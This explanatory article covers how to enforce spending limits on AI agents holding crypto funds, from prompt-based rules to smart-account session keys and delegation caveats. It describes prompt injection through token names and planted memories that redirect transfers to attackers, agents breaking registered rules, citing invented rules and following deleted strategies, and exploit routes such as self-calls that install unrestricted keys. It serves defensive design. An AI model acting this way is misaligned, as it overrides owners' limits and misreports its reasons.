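# Building spending limits, user consent and safe defaults into AI agents that control crypto funds

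## How AI agents come to hold and spend money on a blockchain

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that people can hold balances and pay one another without a bank. Developers now connect language models to these ledgers to build AI agents, which read prices and messages, choose a transaction, and either propose it to the owner of the money or send it themselves. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce run by agents, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and other agents. This definition excludes chatbots that only give advice and trading bots that follow fixed rules.

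The user owns the funds an agent spends, while the operator, often somebody else, builds the agent or runs its servers. A bank can sometimes recall a payment that its customer regrets, but a public blockchain has no such procedure for most transfers. Any safeguard on an agent therefore has to act before a payment settles.

In the example used throughout, a user gives an agent 1,000 USDC, a digital dollar, to trade two tokens, here called RED and BLUE, for a week. The agent can spend at most 100 USDC per day, or 700 USDC over the week, so 300 USDC should stay untouched even if everything else goes wrong.

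### Keys, accounts and contracts

Most work on the subject concerns Ethereum, the most popular blockchain for running programs, and networks compatible with it. An ordinary Ethereum account has a pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner signs each transaction with the private key, anyone can check the signature, and nobody can compute the private key from the public one. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the ethereum.org documentation, the funds always stay on the ledger, and a person holds the private key rather than the funds.

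The key carries full authority, since the network applies no daily maximum and requires no second approval. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of how agents connect to these networks, therefore treats signing power as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it controls the money. An operator who copies an ordinary account's key onto an agent's server gives the agent control of all 1,000 USDC, and any limit must then come from somewhere else.

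A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. The network's computers run it whenever a transaction calls it, and all get the same result. A contract can have an account with a balance but no private key, and its code alone controls that balance. It cannot start a transaction itself. A smart account is a contract account that serves as a wallet, and its developer can write a limit, such as 100 USDC per day, into the code that approves payments.

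Since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, an ordinary account can also point to contract code and behave like a smart account. That code can enforce spending limits, but whoever holds the account's key can remove them by signing a change to the pointer or clearing it.

### Tokens, stablecoins and allowances

Ethereum's native currency is ether. Other currencies on Ethereum are tokens, each of which is a contract that records who owns how much. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) specifies the functions that most token contracts share. An account calls "transfer" to send its own tokens and "approve" to name a spender and an amount. The spender can then use "transferFrom" to move up to that amount of the account's tokens, in any number of withdrawals. This standing right is called an allowance.

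Agents need allowances because exchange contracts collect tokens from the user's account. To buy RED with 50 USDC, the account first approves the exchange contract as a spender, and the contract then pulls in the 50 USDC. The "approve" function takes only a spender and an amount. It has no end date, so an allowance granted for one week's trading remains until the spender uses it up or someone cancels it. The standard also doesn't require the account to own the amount it approves.

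USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value. Circle, the issuer, backs it with cash and similar assets and redeems each unit for one US dollar. Stablecoins suit spending limits because the dollar value of a limit set in ether would change by the hour. Alqithami recommends stating limits in stablecoins and naming which ones count, since a coin can lose its peg. USDC ran on 35 separate networks at the end of June 2026. A contract on one network counts only the spending that passes through it, so a user with funds on three networks needs three limits or an outside service that adds up the spending.

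### Fees, the public queue and trading contracts

Every transaction costs a fee in ether for the computation it uses, which is measured in units of gas. *Gas and fees*, another ethereum.org page, works through a simple ether transfer, which uses 21,000 units. With a base fee of 10 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and a tip of 2 gwei, the sender pays 21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether. The sender owes the fee even if the transaction fails during execution. A spending limit in USDC does not cover these fees, so an agent that keeps resubmitting a failing trade can drain the account's ether without spending any USDC.

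A signed transaction waits in a pool of pending transactions until a validator, one of the computers that take turns adding blocks to the chain, picks it. Anyone can watch this pool, and the order in which transactions run is worth money. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, also from ethereum.org, defines MEV as the most value that can be gained from producing blocks, beyond the standard reward and fees, by including, excluding or reordering transactions.

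How this hurts an agent depends on how trading contracts set prices. Decentralised finance refers to contracts that act as exchanges and lenders. A common exchange contract holds a pool of two tokens and, in its simplest form, keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Suppose a pool with no trading fee holds 10,000 USDC and 10,000 RED, so the product is 100 million. When the agent pays in 100 USDC, the USDC reserve rises to 10,100. The RED reserve must then fall to 100,000,000 / 10,100 ≈ 9,901, so the agent receives about 99.0 RED.

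Suppose an attacker sees the agent's trade in the queue and pays a higher tip to go first. The attacker buys 909.1 RED with 1,000 USDC, so the agent's 100 USDC then buys only 81.9 RED. The attacker immediately sells the 909.1 RED for 1,017.4 USDC, a gain of about 17 USDC before fees. Traders call this a sandwich attack. The agent spent 100 USDC and stayed within the daily limit, but the user is still about 17 per cent worse off on the trade. If the agent's transaction had set a minimum of 98 RED, the exchange contract would have cancelled it.

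Lending contracts can cause slower losses. A borrower deposits tokens worth more than the loan, and if the deposit's value falls too far, other participants can repay the debt and take the deposit at a profit. An agent that borrows on Monday can lose the user's deposit on Thursday without sending another transaction. A daily spending cap is poorly suited to preventing this. In the running example, the user wants only swaps, so the allowlist, a list of the only contracts the agent may use, should exclude lending contracts.

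### One trade from instruction to settlement

Suppose the agent buys RED with 50 USDC on the second day. Alqithami divides such an action into six stages: observing, reasoning, planning, authorising, executing and verifying. Some stages offer more chances to enforce a limit than others.

The operator's software first gives the model the user's instruction, including the limit of 100 USDC per day, along with prices, balances, token names and perhaps news. This limit is soft because the model may misread or ignore it. Such limits have a poor enough record with real money to need separate discussion. The operator can also restrict which sources reach the model, which makes manipulation less likely but does not cap spending.

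The model responds with a proposal, typically a structured request, such as one to swap 50 USDC for at least 49 RED. Ordinary code then processes the request. This is the earliest point at which the operator can set a hard limit, which is a limit in code outside the model that the model's output cannot exceed. For example, the operator can write the swap tool to accept only USDC, RED and BLUE and to reject any request that would push the day's total past 100 USDC.

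The same code turns the proposal into a transaction. The ethereum.org page *Transactions* lists a transaction's fields, including the receiving address, a counter that prevents replays, the fee limits and a data field whose first four bytes select the function to call. A policy engine, software that checks each request against rules before it is signed, can compare these fields with the allowlist. It can also run the transaction on a copy of the chain and check the result. Checking the transaction catches errors made in translating the model's proposal, which a check on the proposal itself would miss.

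Whoever controls the key must then sign the transaction, and can still refuse. A wallet service can hold the key on the user's behalf and decline to sign above the limit, or the software can ask the user to approve each trade by phone. Approval protects users only to the extent that they understand what they are approving. The transaction's data field is a string of hexadecimal digits, and approving it without being able to read it is called "blind signing". A newer format, ERC-7730, lets wallets translate the digits into a plain sentence that names the tokens and amounts.

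The signed transaction then enters the public queue, where a spending limit is hard to enforce. One relay may decline to forward the transaction, but anyone with the signed copy can submit it through another. Private relays hide the trade from sandwich attackers but require trusting whoever runs them. Prices and balances also change while the transaction waits, so the state of the chain at execution may differ from the state the policy engine checked, which is called state drift.

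Finally, a validator puts the transaction into a block and the contracts run. Several of them can still stop the payment. The smart account can check the day's USDC spending against its limit, the USDC contract compares the withdrawal with the allowance, and the exchange contract compares the RED bought with the minimum. If a check fails, every balance returns to its earlier value, except that the fee is still charged. Once the network has finalised the block, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it. A monitor that detects a bad trade afterwards can alert the user or revoke the agent's authority, which can protect the remaining funds but can't recover the 50 USDC already spent.

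### Five ways to connect an agent

Alqithami selected 317 works from 3,270 records and sorted their designs into five patterns, ordered by how much authority the agent has.

| Pattern | What it would mean in the running example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analysis | The agent reports on RED and BLUE, and the user trades by hand | False or stale data |
| Simulation and intent generation | The agent drafts a swap and shows a simulated result, and the user signs | The user approves a harmful draft |
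| Delegated execution | The agent signs with a restricted key, which the user's smart account accepts only for these tokens, this week and this daily amount | Gaps or bugs in the rules |
| Autonomous signing | A signing service signs what the agent requests after a policy check, and nobody approves single trades | Takeover of the agent, the key or the service |
| Multi-agent workflow | One agent proposes a swap, others vote on it, and another executes what passes | Collusion among the agents |

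Designers tend to move down the table for convenience. Having a user approve every swap slows trading, so they turn to delegated execution. Rules inside a contract are slow and sometimes costly to change, so they then turn to signing services that can adapt their checks to the market. For significant sums, Alqithami advises starting with simulation or delegated execution. The running example uses delegated execution, and the survey illustrates that pattern with a cap of 100 USDC per day, among other examples. Mao and colleagues use a four-level scale from advisory to fully autonomous. The running example is at the third level, "delegated", where the agent acts within set policies and people review the results from time to time.

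The table ranks designs by what the agent may do. It shows much less about who can change the rules, which may matter more. A signing service whose rules only the user can edit protects the user from the operator better than a smart account whose rules the operator can rewrite, even though the smart account looks safer.

### Four failures and the meaning of "structural"

An agent can put funds at risk by mistake, without any attacker. Mao and colleagues point out that a model can reason correctly about a trade and still produce the wrong transaction, through an encoding error or a wrong unit. Token contracts record amounts as whole numbers, and each token sets its own number of decimal places. USDC on Ethereum has six, so 100 USDC is 100,000,000 in the contract's units. Many other tokens have eighteen. An agent that assumes eighteen for USDC will write 100 USDC as 100 followed by eighteen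 zeros. A transfer of that amount fails because the account does not hold enough USDC, but an allowance for that amount succeeds and lets the spender collect all the USDC in the account, including any that arrives later.

The second failure is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads to steer it away from the user's instructions. On a blockchain, that material includes token names, contract descriptions and transaction memos, all of which strangers can write. A token's name could contain an order to approve a certain address. Attackers have a stronger motive here than in most settings because they can profit directly from the resulting trade. Mao and colleagues add that planted text can stay in an agent's long-term memory and influence later sessions.

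In both cases, the model's output puts the money at risk. A careless operator can cause a loss even when the model does everything right, for example by typing 1,000 where the user said 100, leaving a key in a log file, or widening the allowlist for a test and forgetting to narrow it again. A dishonest operator can cause one even more easily by ignoring the model and sending requests straight to the signing service. Alqithami counts negligent and malicious insiders among the adversaries because their access can bypass controls that everyone else assumes are in place.

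A limit is structural, in the sense that matters here, if it holds whatever the model outputs. The idea can be made exact. Let *o* stand for everything the model outputs during the week, and let *S(d, o)* be the amount of USDC that leaves the user's account on day *d* as a result. The daily limit is structural if

*S(d, o)* ≤ 100 for every day *d* and every possible output *o*.

The formula requires the total to stay under 100 for every output, but tests of a prompt can show this only for the outputs that came up in the tests. The formula also counts all money that leaves, no matter who withdraws it. If the agent grants an allowance on Monday and the spender draws on it on Friday, the withdrawal counts toward Friday's total, and code that adds up only the agent's own transfers will miss it.

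This definition does not cover the operator, so let *a* stand for anything the operator might do with the servers, credentials and settings. The limit binds the operator too only if *S(d, o, a)* ≤ 100 for every *a* as well. Many designs meet only the first condition. For example, a policy engine on the operator's own server stops a confused or manipulated model from spending more than 100 USDC, but the operator can switch it off in a minute. A smart account can meet both conditions if only the user can change its rules or replace its code and the operator's server holds no unrestricted key to the funds.

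Even the stronger condition limits only how fast money can leave the account. A dishonest operator can have the agent buy RED at a bad price, take the other side of the trade through a sandwich attack, and repeat this every day without ever exceeding the 100 USDC cap. The cap also doesn't stop the agent from sending the RED and BLUE already in the account to a stranger. To guard against both, the user needs further rules on where tokens may go and on the minimum the account must receive in return.

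## Limits written into the prompt and what they achieved with real money

The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell it the limit. Before each decision, the operator's software sends the model a text prompt containing the limit, market data and a list of recent trades. The model receives "spend at most 100 USDC per day" as one sentence among many, because it has no separate input for rules.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a function that takes in this whole context and returns a probability for each possible sequence of actions. Adding a limit to the context changes those probabilities. A good model becomes much less likely to propose a 500 USDC trade that exceeds the limit, but it could still propose one.

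Even rare breaches matter when an agent makes many decisions. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week. If it breaks its limit in one decision in a thousand on average, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a week is 1 − 0.999^2016, or about 87 per cent. Real breaches are probably less independent, because the agent sees nearly the same text each time, so a misreading on Monday morning can easily repeat all day.

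### Why models break rules they have read

One cause is the distance between the instruction and the model's later replies. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, models followed even a single instruction less reliably as the conversation went on. In a case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones for $349. Rules containing a number, like that price ceiling, accounted for 63 per cent of the failures to follow a logical rule. A daily spending cap is also a rule of this type.

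An operator can repeat the limit before every decision so that it stays close by in the prompt, but ordinary code should keep the list of current rules. In *StateWise* (2026), a small model with 8 billion parameters followed 89 per cent of its instructions at the first turn and 65 per cent at the eighth. Asking it to write out its current instructions before each answer made the results worse, and only 0.3 per cent of its lists were correct. Larger models may keep better lists, but code can easily keep an exact one.

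Models also break rules that they have clearly registered. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. The prompt contained an environmental regulation on large purchases, and compliant suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. Across all conditions, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and added no other pressure, most models complied every time. When the prompt added that a breach carried a small and unlikely fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent, apparently because the model began to weigh the fine against the savings. An operator who explains a spending limit by describing the cost of exceeding it may weaken the limit in the same way.

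Where a rule appears also affects whether agents follow it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying a bill that still lacked an approval. When told to keep going until the task was done, the models broke the rule in 8.5 per cent of runs if the user had stated it, and in 43.6 per cent if it appeared in an internal document. In 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it.

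These tasks force a conflict that many real tasks lack. When the rule was in a document and the models were told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1 per cent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90 per cent. A trading agent can face the same conflict whenever its user asks for both a profit target and a spending cap. If the cap is in a policy file and the target is in the user's message, the agent is likely to favour the target more often.

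### False memories

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by adding text. Patlan and colleagues, at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, studied ElizaOS, a popular open-source framework for crypto agents. Its agents kept one memory for all platforms and users. The researchers planted false records in that memory, and when a legitimate user later requested a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. Warnings in the prompt did not solve the problem. In a wider benchmark, attacks using planted memories succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time even against the strongest model tested. Further training helped one smaller model much more, cutting the attack's success rate from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent on single-step tasks.

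Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* reports that Shaw Walters, the creator of ElizaOS, said administrators can require validation before an agent pays. Atharv Singh Patlan answered that checking who requested a transfer does not help, because even a transfer the administrator requested would go to the attacker. Code that checks the destination against an allowlist would catch the redirected transfer.

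*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover planted memories. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees.

### DX Terminal Pro's soft and hard controls

All of these results come from tests. DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading tournament that the company DX Research Group ran in February and March 2026, used written limits with real money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the tournament from the operator's side. Anyone can check the trades on the public chain, but the figures on prompts and reasoning come from the company's own logs.

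Users put ether into 3,505 vaults, each a contract account with one agent. All the agents used the model Qwen3-235B. They traded twelve memecoins, tokens that people buy mostly for their popularity, on Base, a network compatible with Ethereum. Every swap cost 2.3 per cent in fees. About every five minutes, the software sent each agent a new prompt, and the agent had to answer with one action: buy, sell or observe. Over the three weeks, the agents made 7.5 million decisions and about 300,000 on-chain actions, with a trading volume of about $20 million. Users could not choose individual trades, but they could change their settings, pause the agent, withdraw ether that was not in tokens, or order an emergency sale.

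| Control | What the user or operator set | Where it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Five sliders | Trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification, each from 1 to 5 | Prompt |
| Strategy text | Up to eight instructions of 1,024 characters, each with a priority and an expiry time | Prompt |
| Maximum trade size | 5 to 100 per cent of the vault's available ether per swap | Operator's servers |
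| Slippage tolerance | A price change of 0.1 to 50 per cent between decision and execution | Operator's servers |
| Token allowlist | The tournament's tokens only | Operator's servers |
| Operator role | Permission to swap, but not to withdraw or to change settings, strategies or ownership | Vault contract |

*DX Terminal Pro*, a skills.sh guide to operating a vault, shows that an owner changed settings by signing one transaction containing seven numbers. Code outside the model enforced two of them, the maximum trade size and the slippage tolerance. The software turned the other five, the sliders, into sentences in the prompt. All seven settings were stored on-chain, which kept a reliable record of what the user had asked for but could make the sliders look more binding than they were. Nothing on the chain checked trades against the sliders.

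Strategy text could also look like a hard limit. The guide includes a sample strategy for the agent of buying the tokens with the strongest volume "while keeping 20% idle ETH", but none of the hard settings enforced such a reserve. With the maximum trade size at 50 per cent, three buys at the maximum would each pass the size check and together leave 12.5 per cent of the ether.

Barton and colleagues describe a policy layer on the company's servers that checked tokens, balances, slippage and position size, and rejected bad requests before submission. They do not report whether the vault contract repeated any of these checks. The contract did allow the operator's key to submit swaps but not to withdraw funds or call arbitrary contracts, so neither a manipulated model nor a thief who copied the key could send a vault's ether to an outsider.

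A dishonest operator would have faced fewer limits than a manipulated model. If the allowlist existed only there, the operator could have swapped a user's ether for a worthless token it had created, without making a withdrawal. There is no sign that anything like this happened. But the operator role is the only hard control in the table that the published account clearly shows binding the company itself.

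Users could also undo the separation by giving an AI coding assistant the vault owner's private key. The guide is meant for such assistants, and its commands use that key. An assistant with the key can raise the maximum trade size to 100 per cent or withdraw the ether. The cap would still bind the trading agent, but only its instructions would restrain the assistant.

### What prompt changes did before launch

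The company revised its prompt 24 times over about three weeks before the tournament. It tried versions on groups of about 2,000 test agents and on 3,000 replayed trading situations, so it could change one sentence of the prompt while keeping the market and portfolio the same. These comparisons are the strongest causal evidence in the study.

Agents justified sales by citing invented rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In early tests, 57 per cent of sell decisions relied on such rules. The developers removed wording that sounded like law, told the model to treat its earlier decisions as context rather than precedent, and forbade it to make up thresholds or named rules. The share fell to 3 per cent.

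That is a large improvement, but measurements like this one rely on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the agents' written reasoning. An instruction not to name invented rules could stop an agent from mentioning them without changing why it sold. The problem also returned in the tournament. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, reports fabrication in 13.3 per cent of trades, falling to 6.1 per cent over three weeks. Among decisions to observe, the share stayed between 41 and 54 per cent. These figures cover all trades and observations, not just sales, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3 per cent, but they suggest the problem wasn't solved.

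The position of a sentence in the prompt strongly affected how often agents cited it. In one version, the statement that every trade costs 2.3 per cent in fees was in the eighth paragraph, and agents cited it in 3 per cent of their reasoning texts. When the developers moved it to the first paragraph and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 74 per cent. More attention to fees was not always better, because some agents became so concerned with the cost that they stopped trading. Fees drove 32.5 per cent of decisions to observe, but this share fell below 10 per cent when the developers put the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10 to 50 per cent.

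The order of instructions also affected which ones the model followed. When the prompt put the user's high-priority strategies after general guidance on how often to trade, the model still held back because of the earlier guidance in 68.6 per cent of its decisions to observe. The developers fixed this by adding instructions before the guidance on when to skip it.

The model treated some numerical limits in the prompt as targets. The developers gave each level of the activity slider a minimum share of turns on which the agent should only observe, intending it as a loose guide to pace. Agents at the highest setting, 5, then traded on 8.3 per cent of turns, less than agents at the middle setting, 3, which traded on 10.7 per cent. Replacing the numbers with comparisons in words restored the intended order. Similarly, when told to "allocate up to 33%", some agents kept trading to bring each holding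 back to a third.

The last result matters for spending limits because an agent may treat "up to 100 USDC per day" as a quota and look for trades to fill it, when the user meant a ceiling. A hard cap would stop the spending at 100 USDC but would not prevent 60 USDC of unnecessary trades within that limit.

### Three weeks with real ether

The company left the prompt and the software unchanged throughout the tournament, so differences between agents came mainly from their users' settings, their portfolios and the market. All five sliders worked in the intended direction. The share of decisions that led to a trade rose from 2.8 per cent at the lowest activity setting to 16.8 per cent at the highest. The trade-size slider had a clearer effect, as agents spent about 2 per cent of their available ether per purchase at the lowest setting and about 95 per cent at the highest. The holding-time and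 diversification sliders had smaller effects, but these still followed the order of the settings.

These are averages over groups of agents, so they give little indication of the most any single agent might do. In the follow-up, for example, agents at the lowest activity setting traded on 3.95 per cent of decisions if they had insistent strategy text, compared with 1.51 per cent for the rest. Barton and colleagues conclude that the slider still limited the text's effect. The company's next system, DXAP, ran from June to August 2026 with the same five sliders and mostly simulated money. In DXAP, strategy text routinely overrode the frequency slider, so a user who had learned what the slider did in one product would have been wrong about the other.

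Sensible settings for each vault did not prevent the vaults from making the same trades at the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents had not communicated, but they ran on the same model and received the same market data, and each purchase raised the volume and momentum in the data the others received next. In a pool like the one in the earlier example, each purchase also raises the price for the next buyer. The company also counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. A maximum trade size limits how much one vault can trade at once, but it doesn't stop a thousand others from making the same trade.

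Most users lost money. According to the follow-up, 16.2 per cent of vaults finished in profit, and the median vault ended with about 49 per cent of its starting balance. The hard limits were not meant to prevent these losses, since a long series of small, permitted trades at 2.3 per cent each can use up a balance just as one bad transfer can.

Users who specified exit conditions or parameter changes ended in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy forms but never the chat, 41 per cent made a profit. Both findings are observational, and users who know to write an exit condition probably also know more about trading. The company also describes the comparison inconsistently, since the follow-up compares the same 4.2 figure with "the median" instead of with users who made vague requests. The pre-launch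 tests give some independent reason to think that clear wording helps the model do what the user meant, but not that it increases profit.

### What the 99.9 per cent figure counts

The company's most prominent reliability figure is that 99.9 per cent of transactions settled successfully, but this covers only actions that had passed the policy checks and gone to the network. If a model proposed 1,000 trades, the checks rejected 200, and 799 of the remaining 800 settled, the success rate would still be 99.9 per cent.

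The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore evidence about the software that builds and submits transactions. Judging the soft limits would require knowing how often the checks rejected the model's requests, and Barton and colleagues count those rejections separately but don't publish a rate. The follow-up also describes the 99.9 per cent as an internal figure from a single source.

The tournament provides little evidence about whether the agents could be manipulated. The organisers fixed the twelve tokens at the start, so a stranger could not plant text in the prompt by launching a token with a malicious name, and the company reports no tests with planted instructions. An agent that reads news, messages or the names of new tokens would face attacks that these agents mostly did not.

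### What belongs in the prompt

Soft limits work best for preferences that code cannot easily check. The user in the running example might want the agent to hold RED for several days, be patient after a sudden price rise, or trade less when the market is quiet. The slider results suggest that a model will follow such preferences on average, and an occasional lapse costs the user little if code also caps the size of each trade.

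Hard limits are worth repeating in the prompt. DX Terminal Pro's prompt told each agent its maximum trade size, even though code enforced the cap. This lets the model plan within the limit, so it wastes fewer turns on trades that the checks will refuse.

Making the model restate a limit is a poor substitute for enforcing it. DXAP's developers asked agents trading with leverage to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position by force. The agents gave the figure on 45 per cent of the turns when they opened a position, but this did not change the position sizes they chose. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8 per cent of the positions with a stated figure and 1.2 per cent of the others. By contrast, the company estimates that an automatic exit at a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain would have improved the return by 0.39 percentage points per position, mainly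 by cutting off the worst losses, though the agents would still have lost money overall.

An agent can also keep following a soft limit after the user withdraws it. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Removing a sentence from the settings does not remove it from the agent's memory, so a user who changes "trade RED and BLUE" to "trade only BLUE" can't be sure the agent will stop buying RED unless code blocks those trades.

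The daily limit of 100 USDC, the 300 USDC reserve and the list of permitted tokens must hold for every possible output, and no wording in a prompt can guarantee that. Wording also cannot bind the operator, who writes the final prompt and can delete the user's sentence from it. DX Terminal Pro linked each decision to its prompt with a hash, a short digital fingerprint, which helps an honest company trace mistakes. But the company's own servers produced the records, so a user who distrusted the company would need other proof of what the model had received.

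## Limits enforced by the account contract

USDC usually leaves an account when the account calls the token contract or when a spender draws on an allowance the account granted earlier. Signed permits, covered in later sections, are a third way. A contract that holds the user's money can check every call it makes, whatever the model outputs, so the limit depends on how completely a developer or the user wrote the rules.

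### A separate account with a small balance

The simplest hard limit is the account's balance. The user opens a second account, puts in only what they can afford to lose, and gives the agent a key to that account alone. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a version for the TON blockchain, which is not compatible with Ethereum. The agent generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The user then creates the wallet contract, which stores the user's address as its owner and the agent's public key. The agent can send any transaction from this wallet. The owner can withdraw the funds, replace the agent's key, or disable the agent by setting the key to zero.

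In the running example, the user would move 700 USDC into the agent's wallet and keep 300 USDC in the main one. Nothing on the operator's server can sign for the main wallet, so a model error, a planted instruction or a dishonest operator cannot move the 300 USDC, even if nobody foresaw the attack.

The 700 USDC have no such protection. TON warns that an agent can spend the entire wallet balance "before the owner reacts", so the agent could spend all of it in the first minute. The user could instead add 100 USDC each morning, but unspent money accumulates, and an agent that trades nothing until the fourth day could then lose 400 USDC. The contracts are also an unaudited developer preview, which TON recommends using only on its test network.

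A separate account works better when its contract enforces rules. *ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026) is a draft design for a "sandboxed" agent wallet that checks each call. The rest of this section covers what such checks can and can't do.

### How a smart account checks a session key

A session key is a temporary signing key that a smart account accepts only for specified actions, amounts and times. The user installs it with their main key, and the operator's server then holds only the session key. Ethereum's *ERC-4337* sets out how a smart account receives and approves requests.

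1. The agent's software fills in a request called a UserOperation. It names the account, the call the account should make, a number that prevents replays, and the fees. The software signs it with the session key.
2. A bundler, a service that collects such requests, first tries out the account's validation code off-chain and drops the request if it fails. Otherwise, the bundler packs it with others into one transaction and sends it to a shared contract, the EntryPoint.
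3. The EntryPoint calls a function named "validateUserOp" on the user's account. The account confirms that the caller is the EntryPoint it trusts and that the signature matches the request.
4. The account's code works out which key signed. For a session key, it looks up the rules the user stored and compares them with the requested call.
5. The account returns its answer, which can include a start and an end time, and pays the fee. If validation fails, the EntryPoint must not execute the request.
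6. If validation succeeds, the EntryPoint passes the call to the account, which calls the exchange. If the exchange cancels the swap, the account still pays the fee.

ERC-4337 never mentions session keys. It leaves the meaning of a signature to each account's code, so the fourth step is only as strict as the account's developer made it. Under the standard, though, the signature covers the call, the fees, the network and the EntryPoint's address, so a dishonest bundler can delay or drop the swap but can't alter it.

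The EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before it executes any of them. This can let spending exceed the limit if the account checks the day's total during validation but updates it only during execution. Suppose the agent signs two swaps of 60 USDC when the limit allows only one. Both pass validation because the recorded total is still zero, and 120 USDC leave the account. Bundlers normally accept only one request per account in each bundle, but a dishonest operator can run its own bundler without that restriction. The account therefore has to record the spending during validation or check the total again during execution.

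A USDC limit does not stop an operator from taking the user's ether through fees. The EntryPoint pays the fees it collects to an address the bundler chooses, so an operator that holds a session key could sign a request with a very high fee, bundle it itself and collect the fee. To prevent this, the account can cap the fees a session key may offer, or the user can keep very little ether in the account. A paymaster, a contract that pays fees on an account's behalf, also removes the need for the account to hold ether.

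The allowlist should also exclude the account's own address. Smart accounts protect functions such as "add a key" by checking who is calling, and some accept calls from themselves. If a session key can make such an account call itself, the agent can install a second key with no rules.

### How a delegation checks a call before and after it runs

The account stores the rules for a session key, but for a delegation the user signs the rules into a message and gives it to the agent, which presents it when acting. *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard, defines how an agent uses such a message. A longer version of the standard lists bounded permissions for AI agents among the intended uses.

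ERC-7710 relies on a Delegation Manager, a contract with permission to call the user's account. Each manager defines the format of a signed delegation and how to check it, so two wallets can both follow the standard and offer very different protection. MetaMask, a widely used Ethereum wallet, publishes the implementation the standard recommends as a complete reference.

As MetaMask's *Delegation* describes, the user signs a delegation that names the agent's address and a list of caveats, and the agent's software stores it. To trade, the software redeems the delegation by sending it with the proposed swap to the Delegation Manager, which verifies the signature. The manager then calls a separate contract for each caveat to check the swap. If they all accept it, the user's account makes the swap, and the caveat contracts can run further checks on the result. A failure at any point cancels the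 whole redemption.

Checks before the swap can cover the contents of the request, such as the contract, function and arguments. After the swap, a caveat can check the result, for example by requiring that the account's RED balance rose by at least 49, whatever route the exchange took.

MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that a delegation without caveats has "infinite and unbounded authority". Each caveat the user adds narrows that authority. If the user leaves the recipient blank, anyone who obtains a copy of the delegation can use it. A recipient can pass a delegation on, but only with equal or narrower authority. For example, a trading agent allowed to spend 100 USDC could allow another agent to spend 50, and every caveat the user set would still apply.

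Caveats can also interfere with one another. MetaMask's developer document *Caveats Enforcers* explains that one balance change can satisfy several caveats. Suppose three delegations in a chain require a treasury to gain at least 1,000, 200 and 300 tokens. With ordinary balance caveats, a single gain of 1,000 can satisfy all three. MetaMask also offers a type that adds the requirements together, so the treasury must gain at least 1,500. The order of caveats matters too, because a caveat that collects a payment can change a balance after an earlier caveat has checked it.

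Each caveat is therefore another contract the user has to trust. *MetaMask Delegation Framework* (Yang and Kravchenko, 2024) reports a 5-person-day audit of four new caveat contracts and changes to the order of the checks. Both auditors worked for the audit team at Consensys, which also develops MetaMask.

### Giving these features to an ordinary account

Most users already have an ordinary account, which can carry a pointer to contract code. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) specifies how the owner sets this pointer. The owner signs an authorisation containing the code's address, a counter and the network's ID, and the network writes the pointer into the account. The account keeps its address and balance, and can then use session keys and delegations if the code supports them. One stated aim of the proposal is to let users create weaker keys, such as one that can spend up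 to 1 per cent of the balance per day.

EIP-7702 sets no limits on the code an account delegates to, which has unrestricted access to the account. Buterin and colleagues therefore want wallets to vet the code and not let applications suggest it. They list mistakes in the code that would let a stranger take over the account. If the code does not require the user's signature to cover the target contract and the call data, whoever relays a signed swap can replace it with a transfer. If anyone can run the code's setup function, an attacker can run it first and become the account's owner.

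The original private key still overrides all of this code. Another proposal on Ethereum's standards site would let an account permanently disable that key. Only the code would then control the account, but the user could no longer use the key to rescue funds if the code were faulty.

### How an application asks for a permission

*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), another draft, defines a standard request from an application to a wallet. The application names the network, the agent's address, the type of permission and its amount, and can add rules such as an expiry time. The wallet shows the request to the user and, if the user approves, returns a string of data that the agent can redeem through ERC-7710. MetaMask has a reference implementation, and TokenPocket's *Request Execution Permissions* documents the same request for a second wallet.

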